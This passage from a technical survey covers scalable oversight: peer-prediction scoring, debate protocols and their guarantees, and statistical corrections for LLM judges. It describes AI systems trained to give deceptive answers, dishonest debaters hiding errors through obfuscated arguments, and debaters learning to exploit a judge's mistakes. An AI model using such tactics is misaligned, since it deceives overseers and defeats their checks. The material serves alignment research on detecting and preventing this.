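ln P(second answer | first answer) − ln P(second answer),

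where both probabilities come from the expert. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the first answer, so it leaves the incentives unchanged, and an answer that tells the expert nothing earns zero. The hope is that a weak expert can supervise strong participants, since predicting an answer with another answer in view may be easier than judging whether it is correct.

Their first theorem requires all participants and experts to share one exact joint distribution of answers. The second drops this requirement. It draws each model's beliefs independently from one population and averages the experts' probabilities, so that individual differences cancel out. Honesty is then within ε of the best strategy, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

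(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how much one participant's answer can change the log probability of another's, and L₀ limits how much two models' log probabilities for an answer can differ.

For a multiple-choice question with four options, I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the stated formula requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. The true requirement is probably higher, because the proof has a term that grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and that term alone is about 7,700. If the answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, the stated formula gives about 1.6 million, and I₀ and L₀ would be far above 1 for texts of that length. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the experts share.

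The experiments used far fewer models, often a single expert and four participants, so the theorem barely applies to them and their results need to be judged separately. In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less.

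They also measured how well the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction worked better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. Language models used as ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The paper's explanation for peer prediction's improvement is that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone and has to rely on the other participant's answer, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and scores lower.

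Other results are much less favourable. One test correlated each method's scores with whether the answers were correct:

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no label tend to be low, but this doesn't explain why the correlation turns negative with larger experts. When they compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the pair of models. The method did better in mathematics, physics and biology than elsewhere, and on general-knowledge questions a category's average score was negatively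 correlated with its accuracy (−0.56). A developer therefore needs some questions with known answers to check that a chosen expert works, which is how Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing one.

Dishonest training reports are a problem here too. Before each prediction, the expert receives three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can pick up a pattern of deception as easily as one of honesty. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower, but two or three deceptive participants scored higher. A 360-million-parameter expert was more robust. With it, switching from deception to honesty raised a participant's score overall, even when three of the four participants were deceptive.

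## Debate with estimated probabilities and noisy judgment

Peer prediction is meant to reward honesty when nobody can check an answer. Debate is designed for a judge who can check small pieces of an answer but not the whole, and the goal is to evaluate the whole answer with only a few such checks. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, argue in front of the judge. Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it, and they narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it by answering one simple question.

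In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice has written a large change to a program. Bob objects that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a single call to a library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library the live system uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the program.

### Narrowing an argument to one step

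Suppose Alice's argument has 1,024 steps. She states what should hold after step 512, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with the half he chose, and after ten rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake in every round, so Bob wins if he can find it each time. If all her steps are correct, she wins whatever he chooses.

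Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge can decide any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes.

The guarantee assumes that the judge evaluates the last step correctly. More exactly, the debate is guaranteed to produce the verdict that the judge would reach by checking every step. If the judge would wrongly approve a particular step, Alice can reach a false conclusion through an argument whose only mistake is that step. Bob loses even if he steers the debate there. A dishonest Bob can likewise defeat a correct argument if the judge would wrongly reject one of its steps.

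### A judge who answers at random

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats the judge's answer to each question as random, because people disagree about hard questions. An argument therefore succeeds with some probability, and the debate has to distinguish arguments that would succeed more than two thirds of the time from those that would succeed less than one third of the time.

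Suppose an argument succeeds only if the judge approves all 1,000 of its steps, and the judge approves each with probability 0.9996. The argument then succeeds with probability 0.9996¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.67. Lowering the probability per step by 0.0007, to 0.9989, reduces the argument's probability of success to 0.33 and reverses the verdict. In general, shifts of order 1/T in each of T steps can reverse the verdict. These shifts are hard to detect because telling 0.9996 from 0.9989 at a single step takes roughly 10,000 judgments, ten times as many as judging every step once.

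The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the argument may be. An argument is K-Lipschitz if replacing the judge with any other judge changes the probability of success by less than

K × the largest change in the probability of any single answer.

K is never larger than the order of T, but it can be much smaller. For arguments that combine 1,000 independent judgments, it works out as follows:

| Rule for success | Chance that each judgment is favourable | K |
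|---|---|---|
| All must be favourable | 0.9996 | about 820 |
| A majority must be favourable | 1/2 | about 25 |
| A majority must be favourable | 2/3 | about 5 |

The protocol has four steps:

1. At each step of the argument, Alice states the probability that a judge would answer yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number, and together these decide, with the stated probability, whether the step counts as a yes. Neither debater alone controls the draw.
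3. Bob may stop the debate at any step. Judges then answer that one question many times, and Alice loses if the share of yes answers is too far from her probability.
4. If Bob never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step decides it.

For example, Alice might be reviewing the research on caffeine and learning. She leaves out a study because she estimates a 3/4 probability that a judge would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, people look at that study alone, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find the flaw.

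An honest debater who is right wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The number of judgments is of order K² and does not depend on the length of the argument, so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. With the constants printed in the paper, the method requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step even at K = 1. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, which the paper says to trust over the printed ones.

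The definition of K also implies that a bias of at most *b* in each of the judge's probabilities changes the argument's probability of success by less than K*b*. An argument that should succeed 80 per cent of the time therefore still succeeds more than two thirds of the time if *b* is at most 0.133/K, which is 2.7 percentage points at K = 5 and 0.016 points at K = 820.

### Obfuscated arguments

Narrowing by halves works only if Bob can find the half with the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how Alice can stop him by breaking an easy question into subclaims that neither debater can answer. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, which had arisen in their own practice debates.

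For example, suppose a large number is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so they know at least one of her ten claims is false. But to find out which, they would have to factor the number, and no known method does that in a reasonable time. If Bob guesses a range, Alice can divide it into ten again. If there is only one factor to find, his chance of ending on a false claim after three rounds of guessing is one in a thousand.

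Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. For a complex task, the argument may be far too long.

### Stability, and a correction to the theorem

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice (the prover) still divides the claim into subclaims, but Bob (the estimator) no longer has to find the mistake. He only estimates how probable each subclaim is, and Alice then has to show where his estimates are wrong.

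This gives Bob an unfair way to attack correct arguments, because he can assign slightly low probabilities to many subclaims at once. The protocol therefore works only for correct arguments that such small changes cannot overturn. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and for any dependence between the errors.

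Suppose a claim is true if most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do. Removing the majority requires overturning a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study is overturned with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always reverses, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, overturning one is enough, and ρ = 50. For a proof whose *q* steps must all hold, ρ = *q*.

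An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. That definition used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. The July 2026 revision instead uses marginal probabilities, the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, then joined as co-authors.

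The difference matters because Alice can challenge only the marginal probabilities. Suppose ten subclaims are all true, but Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each marginal probability is then 0.9, which is off by only 0.1. But given that the first nine are true, his probability for the tenth is zero, which is off by 1. A definition limited to small conditional errors excludes this case, even though Bob's claim makes any conclusion that requires all ten subclaims to be true look certainly false.

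### Prover-estimator debate round by round

With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, a debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no with Bob's probability, and Alice earns 1/256 if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims from which its answer follows by a fixed rule.
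3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims. The protocol draws one combination and applies the rule, which gives a result of 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 otherwise.
4. If Alice said "too low", she earns the result minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by 1/64. If she said "too high", she earns the negative of that amount, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
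5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's marginal probability for it. The multiplier rises to 1/16 and then to 1/4.
6. After three rounds, the judge answers the last subclaim directly. Alice earns the difference between that answer and Bob's probability, again with the sign she predicted, at a multiplier of 1. A fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for this step, so that she cannot adapt her story to it.

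Bob loses whatever Alice earns. His probabilities are the output of an evaluator, and the protocol compares them with his later probabilities and finally with the judge's answer, rather than treating them as correct.

The rising multipliers make lying unprofitable for Bob. For example, consider a shorter debate with one level of subclaims, where the multiplier is 1/16 in the opening and 1/4 in the only round, and the claim is true. If Bob gives the claim a probability of 0.3, Alice earns an average of 0.3/16 = 0.019 in the opening instead of 0.063, which saves him 0.044. Alice then says that 0.3 is too low. If Bob gives correct probabilities to the subclaims, she earns 0.7/4 = 0.175. If he keeps them consistent with 0.3, stability implies that at least one is off by 0.175 or more. She picks that one and earns at least 0.175 on average from the judge's answer. In both cases, Bob loses at least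 0.13 more than he saved by lying.

### Estimates that need not be exact

When Alice is the dishonest one, Bob does not need the true probabilities. He needs probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. The paper uses a version of outcome indistinguishability, a notion related to multicalibration. Let *h* be Bob's rule for assigning probabilities, and let a test be any function *f*, with values between −1 and 1, of the question *x*, an answer and Bob's stated probabilities. Bob's rule is indistinguishable from the truth, up to δ, if every test in a chosen class satisfies

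|average of f(x, true answer, h(x)) − average of f(x, answer drawn from h(x), h(x))| < δ.

Ordinary calibration uses only tests based on the stated probability and the answer. Here the class of tests contains all those computable with a limited number of calls to Alice, including her choice of which subclaim to dispute.

In the prime number example, suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob can give each of Alice's claims a probability of 0.9. If she picks a claim at random, says that 0.9 is too low and has the judge settle it, she earns 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. Bob is a poor evaluator by the log score, since he gives the correct combination of answers a probability of only 0.1 and scores −2.3 nats, while an exact evaluator would score zero. The protocol tolerates this error because Alice cannot exploit it.

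The theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of levels.

**Completeness.** Suppose an honest Alice can answer the question and every subclaim correctly on all but a fraction γ of questions, and her argument is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any Bob, however powerful.

**Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice there is a Bob, only moderately more complex than she is, who holds her average earnings to at most

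(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a tolerance that one can choose.

Only completeness needs stability. If all of Alice's correct arguments for a claim are unstable, the protocol may reject the claim, but unstable arguments don't make the protocol more likely to accept a false claim.

### The price of the tolerance

With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the honest reward is 1/4⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.0039. The tolerance η must be much smaller, or a dishonest Alice could earn as much as an honest one. If η is 5 per cent of the honest reward, it is about 0.0002. The size of the estimator in the proof grows with 1/η², which is then (20 × 256)², or about 26 million.

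There are other factors, because Bob must give a probability to each of the 2^*q* combinations of answers to *q* subclaims. The full bound is a constant multiple of

q × 2³ᵠ × n × d²/η²,

where *n* is the length of the question. With six subclaims, four of them true, a majority vote has ρ = 4, and the bound comes to about 370 trillion times *n*. With 99 subclaims it would be astronomical. These figures describe what is enough for the proof, and a trained model might need much less. But the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him through repeated corrections that require the true answers, so nobody can carry out the construction, and training has to find him some other way.

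A second theorem describes the result of successful training. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can. With the 5 per cent tolerance, Alice answers more than 75 per cent of questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. This requires her to be able to find solvable subclaims and stable arguments on all but about one question in 5,000. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, her accuracy exceeds 95 per cent, but 1/η² rises to about 655 million.

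### An optimal protocol for stable arguments

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes most of this burden. Alice states the answers to her own subclaims. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the lowest level, the judge checks Alice's answer.

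A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob assigns each subclaim a weight so that every sensitive block weighs at least 1 and the total weight of all subclaims is as small as possible. That minimum total is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ of the stability condition. Bob then picks subclaims in proportion to their weights.

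Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim. Her majority disappears only if she is wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob gives each supporting paper a weight of 1/17, and the weights add up to 3.9. If her conclusion is false, a paper chosen at random from the 66 exposes a false answer with probability at least 17/66, or about 26 per cent. In general, if her conclusion is wrong, her false answers form a sensitive block, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ in each round and catches her at the end with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

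For ρ = 4 and *d* = 3 this is 1/64, so 191 repetitions are enough to catch a wrong answer with 95 per cent probability. The judge answers at most 191 questions, compared with 970,299 for a full check of three levels with 99 subclaims each. The guarantee also holds for every question instead of on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer needs a strategy fitted to Alice's.

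Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the judge questions and observe the answers. When every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the last-level questions are all different, a protocol needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgments to be right with probability 1 − ε. In the example, it needs at least 58 judgments to be right with 95 per cent probability.

The protocol assumes an exact judge, with whom an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss proves that she is wrong. If the judge can err, repeating the debate makes this rule fragile. When the judge errs independently on 1 per cent of questions, an honest Alice has an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one of 191 debates. The solution is to count her losses. An honest Alice loses 1 per cent of debates and a wrong one loses at least 2.5 per cent, so about 800 repetitions can distinguish the two, misclassifying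 each around 5 per cent of the time.

A similar stability condition removes the need for Bob. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider computations whose result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the judge's answers change. A single AI system can prove the result of such a computation, because a false result requires many false answers and spot checks will find one. The version that needs the fewest judgments uses close to 1/ε of them. Cryptographic methods stop the system from changing its answers once it knows which ones the judge will check. The same stability condition protects the result if the judge is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the questions.

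### Judges with systematic errors

Random errors partly cancel when an argument combines many judgments, but systematic errors may not. Suppose an argument has three levels of claims, and each claim rests on a majority of 66 out of 99 subclaims. If the judge gets each last-level question wrong independently with probability 0.1, the majority shrinks to about 63 to 36 on average and disappears about 18 times in a million, so the levels above receive almost perfect answers. But if the errors fall in the worst places, 17 wrong subclaims are enough to reverse each claim, so 17³ = 4,913 wrong judgments out of 970,299, or about half a per cent, can reverse the conclusion.

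Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had left open whether debate could work with a judge who gives wrong answers to some set of questions. Irving (2025) proposes a partial answer in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then choose any set of questions up to that fraction and change the judge's answers to them as he likes. With debaters of unlimited power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of changes. The judge's real errors are one such set, so the argument survives those too.

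Irving points out that a judge's error fraction depends on which questions are counted. A judge might be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions people ordinarily ask, but trained debaters might raise strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1 per cent. Explanation methods raise the same problem when they choose masks that hardly ever occur in the evaluator's validation data. After training, one can observe the debaters' questions and measure how often Bob's marks apply to them, but one must still assume that the judge's errors are equally rare among those questions.

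In the discussion of the post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when there are no correct answers to compare with the judge's. He also worried that Bob could rewrite every answer relevant to one particular question, since those answers would cover only a tiny fraction of all possible questions. One reply suggested estimating ε by having larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample. The other suggestion was to raise ε until debate stops producing useful work and then lower it slightly. That would show how much protection debate can have while remaining useful, but not whether that protection is enough.

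*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety research involves many tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The online version adds that debate may not help with these tasks, because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. The 66 supporting papers in the example above are strong evidence if their errors are independent, but if they all used the same faulty dataset, one mistake can invalidate them all. The stability condition allows for correlated errors, but only by requiring each individual error to be improbable.

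### Experiments with people and models as judges

Experiments have tested simpler debates than the ones in these theorems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who start with a wrong belief, a common source of systematic error. In their experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

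Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI system argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is not a significant change. The improvement is encouraging, but these judges were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, far from the exact judgment that the theorems assume. (They judged whole debates, however, and the theorems require correct answers only to the much narrower questions at the end.)

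Models gave mixed results as judges. In tests without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this drop may be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also tested juries, which earlier theoretical work had suggested as a protection against systematic errors. Weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. No method of combining judges significantly improved the accuracy of groups of models. When copies of the same model deliberated, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than a mistaken minority adopted the right one. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. This fits the idea that a jury helps only if its members make different mistakes.

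Debate also depends on the critic's ability. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming or logic problems and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. Adding the critic reduced the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points for three of five pairs of models. It made no difference for the other two, in which the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges in those pairs also tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result agrees with one part of the theory, that a judge gains little from a Bob who can't tell where the mistakes are likely to be.

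*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with earlier positive results for simple methods of this kind. Its reanalysis found that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Training is a harder test of the judge than a one-off evaluation, because debaters get many chances to learn what persuades it. Carro and colleagues report that, in a 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. In another experiment that year, Kenton and colleagues found that models exploited the reward less after debate training than after standard training on an AI model's feedback.

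## Measuring accuracy with an imperfect judge

Developers also use judges outside debates, to measure how accurate a model is. Experts are often too slow or expensive to mark thousands of answers, so a language model marks them instead, and the developer reports the share it accepts as the tested model's accuracy. That share can be far from the true accuracy, however many answers the judge marks. Statisticians have two main ways to correct it, and both need a calibration set, which here means a few hundred answers that people have also marked. Both methods correct an average over many answers but don't show which individual verdicts to trust.

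### From true accuracy to the share accepted

A judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. (It matters even more when a system draws many answers and keeps one that the judge accepts.) If the model's true accuracy is θ, then

share accepted = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

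Suppose model A is truly 60 per cent accurate and model B 65 per cent. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 on both, but its specificity is 0.7 on B and only 0.5 on A, perhaps because A's wrong answers are more fluent. It accepts

- 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 74 per cent of A's answers
- 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 69 per cent of B's answers

The worse model comes out five points ahead, and marking more answers only makes the wrong order look more certain.

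The raw share also misleads when the judge treats all models alike. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the raw share equals the true accuracy only at 75 per cent. A model that is 40 per cent accurate would score 54 per cent, and one that is 95 per cent accurate would score 87 per cent.

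### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the formula for θ gives

θ = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The calibration set provides estimates of sensitivity and specificity. With the correct rates for each model, the formula recovers accuracies of (0.74 + 0.5 − 1)/0.4 = 0.60 for A and (0.69 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.65 for B.

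Human labels are expensive, so a developer may measure the judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for the next, assuming they depend only on the judge. Correcting both models' scores with the rates measured on B gives (0.74 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 73 per cent for A and 65 per cent for B, which increases A's mistaken lead from five points to eight.

When both models' scores are corrected with the same error rates, the specificity cancels out of the difference, and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. Since J lies between 0 and 1 for any useful but imperfect judge, the correction widens the gap but cannot reverse it. If the raw order is wrong, the corrected order is wrong too.

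Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that A's estimate picks up when it borrows B's rates:

error = [θ_A × (A's sensitivity − B's) − (1 − θ_A) × (A's specificity − B's)] / J_B.

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.133, the difference between 73.3 and 60 per cent.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the error rates. It measures directly how far the judge's verdicts overstate or understate accuracy on the labelled answers, and removes that amount from the share accepted among the unlabelled ones:

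accuracy = share accepted (unlabelled) + share right (labelled) − share accepted (labelled).

Suppose people mark 200 of A's answers and find 120 right. On average, the judge accepts 108 of the right answers and 40 of the 80 wrong ones, or 148 in all. It therefore overstates A's accuracy by 28 answers in 200, or 14 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's figure of 74 per cent gives A a corrected accuracy of 60 per cent. The judge overstates B's accuracy by four points, so B's corrected accuracy is 69 − 4 = 65 per cent.

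If the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under evaluation, the judge accepts the same share of both groups on average, so the two acceptance terms cancel and leave the share of right answers. This holds whatever the quality of the judge, so a judge that accepted answers at random would add noise to the estimate but no bias. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) likewise stresses that the method stays valid when the prediction model is misspecified.

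The argument depends on which answers the developer labels. If the developer labels only B's answers and subtracts B's four points from A's score, A gets 70 per cent and still beats B.

A poor judge can add more noise than it removes. To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the judge an adjustable weight λ:

accuracy = share right (labelled) + λ × [share accepted (unlabelled) − share accepted (labelled)].

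Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. When unlabelled answers are plentiful, the best λ is the covariance between verdicts and true labels divided by the variance of the verdicts. This gives 0.50 for A and 0.64 for B. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so its estimate becomes unstable when the judge is weak.

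For 200 labelled answers per model and unlimited unlabelled ones, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own rates | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| Original PPI | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| PPI++ | 3.1 | 2.6 |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than using the human labels alone. PPI++ does better, but 200 labels are still too few to distinguish the models. If the two sets of questions are independent, PPI++ requires about 510 labels per model for a 95 per cent interval around a five-point gap to exclude zero. Using human labels alone would require about 720.

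### Sign reversal on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler tested these methods by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used one third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction applied the judge's error rates measured on Qwen 2.5 to both models.

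With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's were as follows, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Raw share accepted | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Rogan-Gladen, own rates | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
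| PPI++ | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

In biology, the judge accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's right answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. As a result, Gemma, the better model, came out 13 percentage points behind on raw scores. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval was then more than 100 points wide because J for Gemma was only 0.094.

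PPI++ got the direction of the gap right, but its interval missed the true value. Fiedler links the miss to the low quality of the judge, but an unlucky sample of labelled questions seems a better explanation. All the estimates rest on one random split, and a 95 per cent interval misses one time in twenty even when everything works. The published figures imply that Gemma got about 81 per cent of the calibration questions right, against 77 per cent of the test questions, while Qwen got about 68 per cent, against 72. Human labels on the calibration questions alone would thus have put the gap near +0.13. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave almost the same PPI++ estimate (+0.137) from the same calibration questions.

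Fiedler proposes checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a correction. In biology the difference was −0.289, with an interval from −0.456 to −0.125, which is a clear warning. In mathematics J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference, from −0.253 to +0.016, included zero, so the check looked fine. Yet the shared correction put Qwen clearly ahead when the two models were practically tied. The same happened with Gemma 4 31B as the judge (−0.057, with an interval from −0.106 to −0.010), although J differed by only 0.03 between the models.

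An interval that includes zero can also include differences large enough to do harm, as this one did. Another weakness is that J adds sensitivity and specificity together. If the judge is more lenient towards A, with a sensitivity of 0.95 against 0.85 and a specificity of 0.65 against 0.75, J is 0.6 for both models, but using B's rates for A overstates A's accuracy by 0.1/0.6, or 17 points. Comparing the two rates separately is safer. In the mathematics case, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 0.887 for Gemma and 0.947 for Qwen, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. For Gemma 4 31B, even this comparison would have narrowly failed to detect the problem.

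The gap between two models' raw scores is sometimes correct by luck. On engineering questions, Gemma 4 31B's raw gap was +0.012, equal to the true gap, because the judge underrated both models by about the same amount.

### When the questions change

Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan-Gladen correction on the ground that calibration sets are often old. A developer may have labelled answers to one set of questions and now want to grade answers to another, on which the model is more or less accurate. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets, Rogan-Gladen remains correct but PPI does not.

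Suppose B's labelled answers come from an easier set, on which B is 80 per cent accurate. The judge accepts 78 per cent of them, two points below B's accuracy, so PPI adds two points to B's score on the new questions, raising it from 69 to 71 per cent. PPI++ gives a worse estimate, 75 per cent, because it starts from the labelled accuracy of 80 per cent. Rogan-Gladen still gives 65 per cent.

Each method therefore depends on a different assumption. PPI assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of those under evaluation, which the developer can ensure by drawing them at random. Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same across answers. Fiedler's biology results show how much these rates can differ between two models, and they may also differ between easy and hard questions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) relaxes this assumption by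 building the error rates into the estimation and letting them vary between groups of answers.

### Comparisons of the estimators

When a random calibration set is available, PPI++ is a better choice than Rogan-Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples even the original PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance that any standard estimator can have. In the paper's simulations where the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

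They also used 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and a random tenth of the votes served as the calibration set. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90 per cent intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Original PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
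| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, intervals based on the raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should. But by the standard formula, a calibration set of 41 to 49 votes would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide without any judge, so the judges seem to have saved no labels.

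Lee and colleagues reached a similar result for the Rogan-Gladen correction. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.854 before the corrected judge can beat the same number of human labels. At 0.854 the judge helps only if the model being evaluated is about 50 per cent accurate, while at 0.9 it helps for accuracies between 17 and 83 per cent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

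### Certifying a low failure rate

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that a model fails less often than some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts this limit on true failures into a limit on the judge's rejections, then lowers the new limit to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

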